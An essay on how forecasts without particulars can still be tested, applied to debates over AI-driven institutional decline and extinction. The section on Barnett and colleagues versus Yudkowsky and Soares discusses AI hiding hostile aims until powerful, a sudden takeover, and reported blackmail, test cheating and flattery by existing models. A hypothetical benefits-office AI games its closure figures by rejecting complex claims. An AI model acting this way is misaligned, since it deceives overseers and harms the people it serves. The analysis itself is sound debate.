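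Alexander Fleming made a prediction of this kind in his 1945 Nobel lecture. He warned that people who took too little penicillin would expose microbes to doses that didn't kill them and so make the microbes resistant. He knew from the laboratory that such doses had this effect, and he named a cause that people could look for and avoid. He did not say which microbes would become resistant, in which hospital or by which mutation, and in 1945 he could not have known.

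The social theorist Jon Elster argues that social science has few laws but can explain events in a weaker way, through its many mechanisms. These are common, recognisable causal patterns, but we often don't know what sets them off or what their overall effect will be. For example, growing up with an alcoholic parent leads some people to drink heavily and others not to drink at all. We can recognise both patterns when we see them, but we can't predict which one a particular child will follow.

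Two mechanisms may also push in opposite directions at once, as when computers made it cheaper for companies both to deal with suppliers and to run their own branches.

*Mechanistic explanation in social contexts* points out that, on Elster's view, we may be able to explain less as we learn more about causes. If we know only that children copy their parents, a heavy drinker with an alcoholic father seems easy to explain. If we then learn that such families also push children away from alcohol, we no longer know why this child became a drinker instead of avoiding alcohol. The first explanation was satisfying partly because we didn't know about the opposing effect.

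A forecaster who has a mechanism for each outcome can explain whatever happens. Popper noticed this about Adler's psychology, which traced behaviour to feelings of inferiority. He imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. An Adlerian could say that the first man needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime, and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Feelings of inferiority would explain both acts, so neither act is evidence for the theory.

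Elster's mechanisms can still lead to predictions. In *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*, the philosopher Heather Douglas suggests thinking of explanations as tools for generating new predictions. For example, an explanation of why one child of an alcoholic drinks and another doesn't might lead a researcher to expect that the drinkers were closer to the alcoholic parent. That prediction may be false, but researchers can test it. A mechanism that yields no such prediction shows at most that an outcome is possible, which isn't enough reason to expect it.

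### Patterns without particulars

In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), the economist Friedrich Hayek uses the term "pattern predictions" for forecasts that, on principle, describe general features of what will happen but not the individual parts.

He thought social science was often limited to such predictions because of what he called organized complexity. When only the averages of a system's many parts matter, a scientist can use statistics and ignore the individual parts. In a market, however, the result depends on how particular people are connected and what each one knows, and no observer can collect all that information. So an economist may know that prices will move until supply matches demand, but be unable to calculate what the prices will be.

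Hayek's example is a ball game between players of about equal skill. To predict the result, we would need to know the state of every player's attention, heart, lungs and muscles at each moment. We can't know that, but if we know the rules of various games, we can soon tell which one people are playing and what kinds of moves to expect. If we think they are playing football, but a player picks up the ball and runs with it and nobody objects, we were wrong about which game it is.

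Hayek called pattern predictions "a second best", but he insisted that they "can be falsified" and so tell us something about the world. He made one in his lecture, arguing that high unemployment was "bound to occur" once inflation stopped accelerating. Governments had kept unemployment low for decades by increasing spending and the money supply, and he argued that this drew workers into jobs that would last only while the new money kept coming. He gave no date or figure and named no industry.

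In the United States, inflation fell from 13.5% in 1980 to 3.2% in 1983, and unemployment reached 10.8% at the end of 1982. Hayek's prediction came true, but this was weak support for his explanation, because economists who rejected it expected much the same. They thought the high interest rates used against inflation would reduce spending, so firms would sell less and lay people off. To distinguish his view from theirs, Hayek would have needed a way to identify in advance the industries that inflation had expanded, and then evidence that the job losses were concentrated there. He admitted in the lecture that he could not test his theory statistically.

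A later case goes against Hayek. Between June 2022 and December 2023, American inflation fell from 9.1% to 3.4% while unemployment stayed below 4%. A supporter could reply, perhaps fairly, that Hayek was talking about the results of decades of inflation, not of a single burst. But he had not said how long inflation has to last before the harm is unavoidable, so it's hard to tell whether this case refutes his theory or falls outside it.

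Hayek also warned that people may accept a false theory because its causes are easy to measure, and reject a true one because its causes aren't. This is the lecture's most useful point for someone defending a vague account, since the loss of human influence may be harder to measure than wages or sales. But a theory isn't more likely to be true because it is hard to measure. Hayek still said that a general rise in wages would count against his own theory if it didn't cause unemployment while the money supply stayed the same.

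### A climate forecast without any weather

Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald showed how strict a test a forecast without particulars can face. In 1967 they published a computer model of what carbon dioxide does to the temperature of the atmosphere. It contained no countries, oceans, seasons or storms. It represented the whole Earth as a single column of air and worked roughly like this:

1. At each height, the model calculates how much heat the air gains and loses through radiation.
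2. If the air near the ground becomes much warmer than the air above it, rising air carries some of the heat upwards.
3. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which also traps heat, so the model adds the extra vapour and calculates again.
4. The calculation continues until the column is no longer gaining or losing heat.

Manabe and Wetherald then doubled the carbon dioxide, from 300 to 600 parts per million, and the surface warmed by 2.36 °C. When they kept the amount of water vapour fixed, it warmed by only 1.33 °C, which showed how much of the result came from the third step. Other scientists could then check separately whether the air becomes moister as it warms.

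In the model, each doubling of carbon dioxide added about the same amount of warming, so a rise from *C*₀ to *C* should eventually warm the surface by about

2.36 × log₂(*C* / *C*₀) °C.

Carbon dioxide rose from about 322 parts per million in 1967 to about 425 in 2024. The formula gives 2.36 × log₂(425/322), or about 0.9 °C, and the Earth warmed by a little over 1 °C in that time. The close match is partly luck, because other gases also warmed the planet, some pollution cooled it, and the oceans delay the full effect.

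Another result from the model provided a better test. As carbon dioxide increased, the surface and lower atmosphere warmed, but the stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 to 15 km up, cooled. Air in the stratosphere gets most of its heat from ozone, which absorbs sunlight, and loses heat largely because carbon dioxide radiates it into space. With more carbon dioxide, more heat escapes while the supply from the sun stays the same.

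If a brighter sun were warming the Earth, the stratosphere should have warmed too. Satellites have measured its temperature since the late 1970s, and it has cooled while the surface warmed. Ozone loss explains some of this cooling, so the cooling alone would not have shown that carbon dioxide was the cause. But ozone loss doesn't explain the warming at the surface, while carbon dioxide explains both changes.

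Popper's argument does not affect this forecast, even though future carbon dioxide levels depend on inventions that nobody in 1967 could have described, such as cheap solar panels. Manabe and Wetherald worked out what would happen if carbon dioxide doubled, without trying to predict how much fuel people would burn.

They also had a large advantage over social scientists, because physicists had already measured in laboratories how gases absorb and emit radiation. Social scientists have no laws of comparable precision, and a global average temperature is the kind of statistical quantity that Hayek thought easier to predict than the outcome of a market. The model still shows that a forecaster can leave out every particular event and make a claim that could easily have turned out false, though it doesn't show that social forecasts can be as accurate.

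### Five things a forecaster can still provide

Inventions, accidents and hidden information may make it impossible to give dates and particulars. None of the arguments above prevents a forecaster from providing the following:

1. **A named cause and the channel through which it works.** Without these, nobody can tell whether the process has started. "Technology will change companies" names a cause but no channel.
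2. **An early effect and its direction.** This takes the place of a date. A forecaster who doesn't know when a cause will become strong can still say what should follow soon after it does, so that "not yet" stops being a good answer.
3. **The conditions under which the forecast holds.** Society is not isolated like the solar system, so the forecaster has to say what could interfere, including people who hear the warning and act on it.
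4. **A result that would count against it.** The forecaster should name this beforehand, because afterwards it is easy to find an explanation like Lenin's genius.
5. **A difference from rival explanations.** An effect that everyone expected anyway, like unemployment in 1982, does little to show whose explanation is right.

Predicting the direction of an effect is sometimes not enough to distinguish a theory from its rivals. Arthur Eddington's observations of a 1919 eclipse supported Einstein's theory that the sun's gravity bends starlight. But as Popper mentions in a footnote, older physics could account for about half of the effect if light behaved like a stream of particles, so astronomers had to measure how far the light bent. Social forecasters can rarely predict amounts that well, so they usually need a second effect that would not be expected under a rival explanation, just as stratospheric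 cooling helps distinguish greenhouse warming from warming by the sun.

A social forecast can meet these requirements too. In 1986, Malone and colleagues forecast that computers would lead firms to buy more from suppliers, and they gave the cause, the channel and the main condition. The last two entries in their column follow from their reasoning.

| | Manabe and Wetherald, 1967 | Malone and colleagues, 1986 |
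|---|---|---|
| Cause and channel | Carbon dioxide traps heat near the ground and radiates it away higher up | Computers make coordination cheaper, which removes the main disadvantage of buying from others |
| Early effect | Warmer surface, colder stratosphere | Firms do less in-house after they invest in computers |
| Conditions | Carbon dioxide rises and the sun's output stays about the same | The product is easy to describe and not made for one customer |
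| Result that would count against it | The stratosphere warms along with the surface | Firms that invest heavily in computers bring more work in-house |
| Difference from a rival | A brighter sun would warm both | If cheap foreign labour were the cause, firms with few computers would hand over just as much work |

The forecast about firms meets all five requirements but still turned out to be incomplete, because meeting them makes a forecast possible to check but doesn't make it true.

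Abandoning a theory at the first bad result would also be too strict. The philosopher Imre Lakatos made this objection to Popper, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with the discovery of Neptune. In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory implied. Two astronomers calculated where an unknown planet would have to be if its pull were the cause, and an observatory in Berlin found it there. Popper saw this as a test that Newton's theory had passed. Lakatos argued that if nobody had found the planet, astronomers would have blamed the telescope, the atmosphere or something hiding the planet rather than give up on Newton.

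Something similar did happen with Mercury. One of the two astronomers, Urbain Le Verrier, proposed another unknown planet to explain its orbit. Astronomers searched for it for decades and never found it, but they kept Newton's theory until Einstein explained the orbit in 1915. A forecaster should likewise be allowed to change an account of society that runs into trouble, as long as the change gives other people something new to check. Astronomers knew where to look for Le Verrier's planets, but the appeal to Lenin's genius gave nobody a way to test it.

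## Does leaving out detail make a forecast safer or emptier?

A forecaster who names a cause, an early effect and a set of conditions gives people more to check but also has more ways to be wrong, as Christiano pointed out. His critics are right too, because events can't support a forecast that would have fitted any outcome.

### Five likely steps

Two things can't happen together more often than either of them happens at all. In symbols, P(*A* and *B*) ≤ P(*A*). Suppose someone predicts how an office that pays disability benefits will stop serving claimants:

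1. The office hands most of its decisions to an AI system.
2. Managers judge the system by how many claims it closes each day.
3. The system improves its figures by quickly rejecting complicated claims.
4. The office loses the staff who would have noticed.
5. Claimants try to get the rules changed and fail.

If each step in a forecast has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that the whole forecast is right falls from 80% with one step to 33% with five. A five-step forecast is therefore probably false even though each step is likely. If the forecaster adds that this will happen first in Denmark, and Denmark has a 1 in 20 chance of being first, the figure drops below 2%.

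But 33% is only the chance of this particular story. The office could also stop serving claimants because of a budget cut, or because it can't replace a supplier whose software works badly. Someone who predicts only that the office will stop serving claimants is right in all of these cases, so leaving out detail makes his forecast safer in the sense that it has at least a 33% chance of being right.

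Multiplying the probabilities of steps can also make a danger look too small. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, his critique of that detailed scenario, Gary Marcus gives each of eight steps a 5% chance and gets about 4 in 100 billion. He treats the steps as independent for simplicity. If the first step made each of the others 50% likely, the result would be ten million times higher. It would still be the chance of one scenario rather than of AI causing a disaster.

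### The invasion of Poland

Professional forecasters can judge a more detailed scenario more likely than a less detailed one. In a 1983 paper, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman describe testing 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of the same suspension together with a Soviet invasion of Poland.

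The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. These estimates can't both be right, because every future that contains both events also contains the suspension. Each person saw only one version, so no one contradicted themselves, but the average estimate for the longer version was more than three times as high.

Tversky and Kahneman think people start by estimating how likely a suspension would be if there were an invasion. That estimate is fairly high, and they don't lower it enough to allow for the chance that no invasion happens. In another test, students read about Mr F., a man chosen at random for a health survey, and picked the more probable of two statements about him. 58% chose "has had one or more heart attacks and is over 55" over "has had one or more heart attacks". Only 29% made the equivalent mistake when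 the man over 55 was unrelated to Mr F., so much of the error came from the connection between age and heart attacks.

The longer statements were convincing because they included a plausible cause, which is a problem for anyone who wants forecasters to supply mechanisms. A good story about competition and proxies may persuade readers in the same way as the invasion of Poland did. Readers should therefore treat a mechanism as a list of things to check, and give the forecast more credit only if some of them turn out to be true.

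### What people leave off the list

People also make the opposite mistake and forget about causes that nobody has mentioned. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment, published in 1978, on fault trees, the diagrams engineers use to list the ways a system can fail. Students saw a diagram of reasons a car might not start and estimated how many out of every 100 failures each reason would explain. Some saw six named causes and a category for all other problems, while others saw a diagram with three of the six causes missing.

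| Cause | Full list | Short list |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% |
| Engine | 8% | 12% |
| Starting system, ignition and mischief | 39% | Not shown |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% |

With the short list, the students' estimate for "all other problems" should have risen to about 47%, because that category now included the missing causes. It rose to only 14%, even though the researchers had warned them that the list was probably incomplete. Car mechanics with about 15 years' experience did little better, estimating 22% when the answer should have been 44%. In a second study, people who saw a short list also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start.

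*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study of the same error, found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased but still didn't fully allow for what was missing.

These results are a good reason to take unspecified routes seriously. Someone who has read three detailed stories of institutional decline and rejected them all will probably give too little weight to the stories nobody has written. Slow harms may be especially easy to miss. Slovic and colleagues point out that people had long counted mining accidents among the harms of coal power, but were slow to discover what acid rain was doing to ecosystems.

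However, people can also leave causes of good outcomes off the list, as the classical economists did with coal. The students already knew that cars sometimes fail to start and only had to divide the failures among causes. With AI and institutions, people disagree about whether there will be a failure at all.

### The price of fitting everything

Leaving out detail has a cost, and Bayes' rule lets us calculate it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will make institutions stop serving people, and an 80% chance that institutions will stay about as good or improve. A year later, twice as many government offices use AI. This observation was 90% likely in either case, so the chance of decline is now

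(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.90 = 20%.

Nothing has changed. A defender might feel that events are going as he predicted, but they are also going as his opponents predicted.

Now suppose the forecast includes a mechanism: offices that adopt AI will report better figures, while independent checks find that claimants are no better off. Say this has a 60% chance if decline is coming and a 15% chance if it isn't. If researchers look and find the gap, the chance of decline rises to

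(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.8) = 0.12 / 0.24 = 50%.

If they don't find it, the chance falls to 0.08 / 0.76, or about 11%.

Before anyone looks, there is a 24% chance of finding the gap and a 76% chance of not finding it, and the average of the two resulting probabilities is still 20% (0.24 × 50% + 0.76 × 10.5%). So a forecaster shouldn't expect a checkable claim to make his forecast look better on average. It gives him a chance to show that he is right, at the risk of showing that he is wrong. Popper made a similar point when he refused to count cases that fitted Adler's psychology as evidence for it.

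The calculation also protects the defender, because if both sides expect the same events for the next ten years, what happens in those years won't be evidence against decline either. People will end the decade with the opinions they started with, based on how convincing they found the original argument.

### Possible or likely?

How much detail a scenario needs depends on its purpose. To show that something is possible, one complete story is enough, even if it is improbable. Ricardo did this with an invented capitalist and an invented machine. Detail helps here because a missing step might be impossible.

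Estimating how likely something is requires a different method. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can "establish the feasibility of outcomes", but warn that they can be "highly misleading" as the main way of estimating probabilities. Besides making long stories seem too likely, scenarios make people underestimate outcomes that could happen in many different and individually unlikely ways. If there are ten independent ways for an institution to fail, each with a 5% chance, the chance of at least one is

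1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%.

That is higher than the 33% for the benefits office, though each of the ten stories on its own would sound far-fetched.

A defender of vague forecasts could say that slow decline might happen in many ways, which would be a good reason not to rely on a single detailed story. If there were ten independent ways, each with a 5% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 40%. But with a 0.1% chance each, the total would be only about 1%. The forecaster still has to explain why the individual chances aren't tiny, and the most useful explanation would be a cause that many of the ways share. The forecaster can therefore use one detailed story to show that decline is possible, then drop its details and argue about how strong the shared cause is.

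### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, uses a well-known argument from chess to suggest that people can predict a result without knowing how it will come about. In his essay *Belief in Intelligence*, he asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov is a highly intelligent chess player if we don't know what moves Kasparov will make. Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to predict different moves for Kasparov and a lesser grandmaster. He would guess the best move he could see for either player, but he can still expect Kasparov to win.

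The argument is sound, but people have unusually good reasons for confidence in chess. They know that Kasparov is trying to win, and the rules say exactly what winning means. They also have records of thousands of games. The Elo rating system uses past results to predict a player's average score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. Against an opponent rated *d* points lower, the expected score is

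1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A chess player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent should score about 0.91 points per game. We can calculate this without predicting any moves, but we need the results of many past games.

Slow decline has no such record, and in most accounts nobody is trying to bring it about. The influence-seeking systems in Christiano's second story would have an aim, so the comparison with chess suits them better, if such systems ever exist. His first story is more like the pinball machine that a reader contrasts with Kasparov in a comment on *Belief in Intelligence*. If we know how likely the ball is to bounce left or right at each point, we can work out that it will reach the bottom. We couldn't work out who will win a chess game from similar probabilities for Kasparov's moves unless we also knew that he was trying to win.

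Nothing steers a ball down a hill, but gravity constantly pulls it downward, so we can predict that it will end up lower without knowing its path. In accounts of slow decline, competition plays the same role as gravity. If competition pushes nearly every company and government to rely on AI in ways that make them serve people less, a forecaster doesn't need to know which institution will fail first.

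To predict a result without predicting the path to it, a forecaster has to know that the pressures towards that result are stronger than the resistance to them. People can sometimes resist such pressures for a long time, as Parliament did when it limited working hours in the mills. Saying that the pressures will win is therefore a claim about mechanism, and critics of gradual disempowerment have been asking for evidence of it.

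### Can detail be dangerous?

Some people defend vagueness by arguing that a detailed case for catastrophe would be unwise or impossible to give. Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, describes three "persuasion paradoxes" that affect arguments about AI causing human extinction:

- **Describing a danger can create it.** The most convincing argument would explain exactly how to kill everyone. Nobody should prove that cheap antimatter bombs are a threat by publishing instructions for one.
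- **A convincing warning can prevent the disaster.** If someone had shown in about 1940 that nuclear weapons would set the atmosphere on fire, governments would have been much less likely to build them.
- **People can't describe a plan that is beyond them.** If we can set out a route to extinction in detail, it doesn't take superhuman intelligence to find it. Novelists have the same trouble with characters who are much cleverer than they are.

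An AI investor complained to Nielsen that "doomers" never explain convincingly how things will go wrong. Nielsen understands the complaint but calls their vagueness "something to celebrate and preserve". He also admits that these obstacles exist whether the worry is "well-founded or total baloney". If so, they support only the weak reading of the defence.

The safety reasons for leaving out detail apply much better to forecasts of extinction than to forecasts of slow institutional decline. A description of how a benefits office comes to reject complicated claims wouldn't help anyone cause a catastrophe, and an official who reads it might fix the office. A detailed account of how companies capture their regulators could teach a lobbyist something, but most lobbyists probably know it already.

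People might well act on a convincing warning about institutions, as Parliament eventually did about factories. Their action could keep a forecast from coming true, but the forecaster could still make it in detail. Their willingness to act would also fit badly with the claim that competition will keep people from reversing the drift even after they notice it. If a good argument would be enough to make them stop, the lock-in is weaker than claimed. A defender can consistently reply that people could still stop now but won't be able to later, though the defender must then say what will change in the meantime and how we would notice.

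The limits of human imagination are a better excuse for vagueness, though mainly about the distant future. A forecaster can't be expected to describe how governments would work if systems far more intelligent than people ran them. The excuse is weaker for the early stages of slow decline, which involve existing technology and ordinary incentives.

### Theories that predict only the end

Barnett and colleagues argue that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions about future superintelligent AI but "no testable predictions about earlier systems". Their main target is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI systems trained with methods like today's will have very different goals from people and will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. They describe a sudden takeover that people get only one chance to prevent, rather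 than a slow decline of institutions.

Barnett and colleagues want predictions about systems that people can already study, not proof that a hostile superintelligence exists. They wrote in November 2025 that millions of people use AI every day and rarely or never catch it plotting to kill everyone. They compare suspecting that AI is only pretending to be friendly to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office wants to poison people, which is possible but implausible without specific evidence. The comparison leaves out that we trust the colleague because people have eaten a great many home-made cookies and almost none were poisoned. There is no comparable record for AI that is more powerful than people.

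Barnett and colleagues' objection that the theory is untestable also conflicts with another part of their essay. Yudkowsky and Soares offer six kinds of bad behaviour by existing AI as evidence of "alien drives", including blackmail, cheating on programming tasks and extreme flattery. Barnett and colleagues reply that people do all of these things, so the evidence fits a theory of "human drives" better. If they are right, the two theories make different predictions about existing systems and the alien one is doing worse, which means it can be tested. Their fairer complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares keep finding that new evidence was compatible with their theory all along, much as Popper said of Marx's followers.

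The best reply is that the theory implies weak systems will look harmless. One reader replied to Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum that dangerous behaviour may not appear until AI is very capable, and that structural arguments "are still valid epistemic tools". S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, adds that no known model could take over or survive without people, so it would gain nothing by trying. S.K. also thinks some existing behaviour really is alien, such as a ChatGPT model's obsession with spirals.

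If a harmless system and a dangerous but weak one would behave alike, good behaviour today is little evidence for either theory. That answers the point about millions of users. But it also means the case for expecting a takeover must depend on the argument that powerful systems will behave differently. Researchers can test parts of that argument now, for example by checking whether systems trained to pursue one goal end up pursuing another.

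This reply doesn't much help someone who predicts slow decline, because it assumes that a dangerous system has reason to behave well below some threshold. The benefits office can decline without any system hiding its intentions. Managers reward the wrong figures, and claimants start to suffer long before the office stops serving them altogether. Someone who forecasts a sudden takeover can consistently say nothing about institutions in 2026, but someone who forecasts gradual decline should be able to describe its first stages or explain why nobody could see them yet.

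Christiano says the early stages would be hard to see because official figures would keep improving. But researchers can look for evidence elsewhere, as they did with New York's crime rate.

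## Does the same precedent serve the opposite conclusion?

People who want AI development to go ahead also argue that nobody foresaw what earlier technologies would do. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) answered people who fear that AI will cause human extinction and concluded that society should "take the plunge".

### Cowen's argument

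According to Cowen, nobody at the start of printing "had any real idea of the changes it would bring", and people at the start of the fossil fuel era knew little more. He thinks we can predict a radical technology's short-term effects imperfectly, but nobody is good at predicting its later ones. He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely. On this view, extinction is one distant possibility among many, and a long argument for it shouldn't impress anyone.

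Cowen also suspects that speculating about the future makes people too gloomy, because it is easier to imagine everything being destroyed than to imagine how a very different society would hold together. This may be true of extinction, but it is less convincing for slow decline, which critics complain is hard to imagine.

Agnosticism doesn't tell anyone whether to go ahead, so Cowen needs more premises. He argues that the calm most Americans have known all their lives is ending anyway, and that stopping AI would not preserve it. He expects immense benefits from cheap intelligence, and he would rather see the United States lead than China. (He also supports work on alignment and has funded some of it.)

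These premises are forecasts too. Cowen expects the good from AI to considerably outweigh the bad, but if nobody can foresee even the medium-term results of AI, it is hard to see how he knows this. Similarly, Justin Weinberg writes in Daily Nous' *Thinking about Life with AI* that saying AI will be as unpredictable as fire or the printing press is itself "a bold prediction".

"No one" is also slightly too strong. According to Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail*, a monk named Filippo de Strata complained to the Doge of Venice in the early 1470s that printers sold suggestive books so cheaply that anyone could buy them. He was describing something that had already begun, and his complaint was about morals, not the religious wars that followed. But he had noticed that low prices let people get books he didn't want them to read.

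### Uncertain, therefore fine?

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because we have no idea how something will go, it will be fine. Alexander had trouble finding a strong version of Cowen's argument, so he considered several things Cowen might have meant.

One argument appeals to base rates, or how often something has happened in similar cases. Alexander replies that the answer depends on which cases we call similar. If there have been 100 major inventions since people began farming, and none killed everyone, the risk looks close to 0%. But he also counts about a dozen times that a more intelligent species succeeded a less intelligent one, and says the older species died out every time, which makes the risk look close to 100%.

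A standard formula for small samples, Laplace's rule of succession, makes both numbers less extreme. If something has happened *s* times in *n* cases, the rule estimates the chance that it will happen next time as

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

The list of inventions gives 1/102, or about 1%, and the list of species gives 13/14, or about 93%. The formula doesn't determine which list to use. Both lists are also poor, because most inventions could never have killed everyone, and a species that gradually evolves into another has not been killed by it.

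People can agree on the cases and still disagree about the lesson. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* argues that farming and industrialization harmed most of the people who lived through the change, though later generations gained. It puts the bad period at about 10,000 years for farming and about 100 for industry. The evidence is thin. The author admits starting from the two cases that suggested the idea, and looked for more by asking ChatGPT to list the largest technological transformations and then say whether each could plausibly have harmed most people at first, a question the author calls leading. The essay also puts over a third of the British population in factories in 1840, far more than Crafts's figures allow. Still, Cowen could accept the main claim, because he mostly cares about the long run.

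Cowen might instead mean that extinction is only one of many possible futures. Alexander answers with the example of an alien starship, 100 miles long, heading for Earth. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders who need uranium. If we list 99 harmless possibilities and one deadly one, the danger seems to be 1%. If we list only that the aliens kill us, help us or ignore us, it seems to be 33%, though we have learned nothing more about them.

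Alexander also rejects the idea that a danger counts as zero until somebody proves it. He recalls that when the new coronavirus appeared in Wuhan, doctors said there was no evidence that it spread between people, but nobody had yet studied whether it did.

His own rule for total ignorance is no better than counting scenarios. He says that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50% chance. But "AI will make institutions worse", "AI will make them better" and "AI will leave them about the same" can't each have a 50% chance, because that adds up to 150%. More usefully, he demands that anyone who calls a danger "distant" give a number and defend it. He puts the chance of extinction from AI at 33%.

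Alexander is a little unfair to Cowen, who doesn't infer safety from uncertainty alone. Cowen also argues that no safe alternative exists, and Alexander doesn't answer this. But his objection to reasoning from ignorance succeeds, and it counts equally against the strong reading of the unforeseeability defence. If nobody knows how AI will change institutions, it doesn't follow that we should expect decline, just as it doesn't follow that things will be fine. Pointing out that decline could happen in many ways doesn't help, since improvement could too.

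The weak reading survives. Alexander's point about the coronavirus even supports it, because missing proof of a danger is not proof of safety.

### The aristocrats who kept their land

Two people in the debate over gradual disempowerment have drawn opposite lessons from the decline of the English aristocracy. Wiblin asked Duvenaud why people wouldn't be safe if they owned all the AI systems and collected the profits. Duvenaud cited the aristocrats, who as far as he understood ended up "a little bit poorer in absolute terms" while the country became much richer.

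A commenter on the gradual disempowerment paper agrees that the aristocracy lost influence but sees little to regret, because individual aristocrats did not necessarily live worse and most other people gained. The commenter argues that people could likewise lose relative power to AI systems and still live well on legally protected property, as retirees do now.

Allen (2017), in *Class Structure and Inequality during the Industrial Revolution*, compared class incomes in England and Wales using tables of each class's size and income compiled by writers of the time. He expressed incomes in "subsistence baskets", each holding enough cheap food and other necessities to keep one person alive for a year. The landed classes' incomes were worth far more baskets in 1867 than in 1688, and all of the increase came by about 1800. Allen leaves out their income from urban property and other investments,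 so by the 1860s they were probably richer than his figures show.

They also kept the land. In 1873, 7,000 people owned over 80% of the United Kingdom, according to the historian Evans. But land was becoming a smaller part of the economy, and *Agriculture, 1860–1914* (2008) reports that farm rents kept shrinking as a share of income until the First World War.

For later years, *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018* (Bond and Morton, 2024) uses records of what hereditary peers owned when they died. It finds that their wealth began to decline only after the First World War. The Conversation's *The British aristocracy* gives the averages.

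| | Earlier | Later | Whose lesson it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landed classes' farm rents as a share of national income | 16% (1688) | 5% (1867) | Both: they lost relative position |
| Subsistence baskets per person in the landed classes | 30 (1688) | 51 (1867) | The commenter's |
| All farm rents as a share of domestic income | about 7% (early 1850s) | 2% (by the First World War) | Both |
| Average wealth of a peer at death, in today's money | over £20 million (early 20th century) | about £5 million (after the decline) | Duvenaud's, but much later than he suggests |

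Duvenaud was therefore wrong if he meant that industrialization itself made the aristocrats poorer. However, later events fit his worry better than the story he told. Reforms gave more men the vote during the nineteenth century, and after 1911 the House of Lords could no longer permanently block most laws. The top rate of inheritance tax doubled from 20% to 40% after the First World War and reached 80% by 1950. Families that had prospered for two centuries lost much of their recorded wealth once other people controlled the laws that protected it.

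The real loss was probably smaller, because peers avoided tax by giving property away or putting it in trusts, and these records do not include that property. Other rich families also lost ground in the same period, so being aristocrats was not the cause of the peers' losses.

A similar sequence could happen with AI. Another reader asked the commenter whether AI systems would earn better returns than people and eventually own everything. Suppose people own 99% of all capital and AI systems own 1%. If people's capital grows by 3% a year and the AI systems' by 10%, the AI systems own half of all capital after about 70 years. By then people are almost eight times richer than at the start. The commenter's description would be accurate for those 70 years. Whether people stayed rich would depend on who made the laws by then, and the aristocrats' history gives some reason to worry.

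The commenter's view that the aristocracy's decline was no bad thing also depends on the rest of the population having gained from it. If AI systems were the main winners, we could reach the same verdict only if their interests mattered morally too. The commenter thinks they might, but we can't use figures on rents and estates to decide whether they do.

### Could anyone have steered industrialization?

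Even someone who correctly expects a great transformation may be unable to influence it. Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, asks what an Englishman in 1780 could have done to make industrialization go well, with a lasting and predictable effect on the world today, and doubts that the man could have done much. A technology can be enormously important without giving anyone a chance to steer it, because steering requires an outcome that is still undecided and that will last once it is settled.

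Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, asked Garfinkel what such a person might have tried. He suggested spreading inventions faster or helping a particular country industrialize first. But Britain did industrialize first, and its dominance had largely faded 200 years later. He and Lempel discussed a possible counterexample, the scientists who met in the 1970s to agree on rules for genetic engineering before it had large effects. Some of their rules lasted, although Lempel thinks some are now outdated and don't cover dangerous newer experiments.

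Garfinkel's doubt is persuasive over two centuries but much weaker over two decades. Owen could not have planned the world of 2018, but he didn't need to do so for Parliament to pass an effective factory law within 20 years of his pamphlet. Kishtainy adds that governments now have policy tools they lacked in the early nineteenth century, though they must be willing to use them.

The doubt is also a problem for both sides. If nobody can predictably improve the outcome of a transformation, precautions against decline are a waste of effort, and Cowen has no grounds to hope for a better result if America leads. Garfinkel himself still thinks work on AI safety and governance is among the better ways to improve the future, because it offers at least some plausible ways to help and few people were doing it.

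### Acting without the particulars

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people could easily change it, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. Once they find out, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission of the 1900s, whose members thought the worst problem with motor cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. By the time the more serious problems became obvious, people had already built towns that were hard to live in without a car.

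But people sometimes foresee a harm and still fail to prevent it. In 1925 the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that leaded petrol would poison people so gradually that almost everyone would be using it before the government noticed. He was right about the harm and how it would happen, but the United States did not ban leaded petrol for ordinary cars until 1996. Companies that profited from it had won the early argument, so better foresight would not have been enough.

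Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and policies that people can easily correct if they prove mistaken. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan give similar advice about AI in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), where they argue for many kinds of defence against its risks, of which alignment is only one. They think resilience, roughly society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, is the most neglected and should become central. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues for resilience as an alternative to drastic measures such as restricting which models companies may release, and considers why governments have been reluctant to invest in it.

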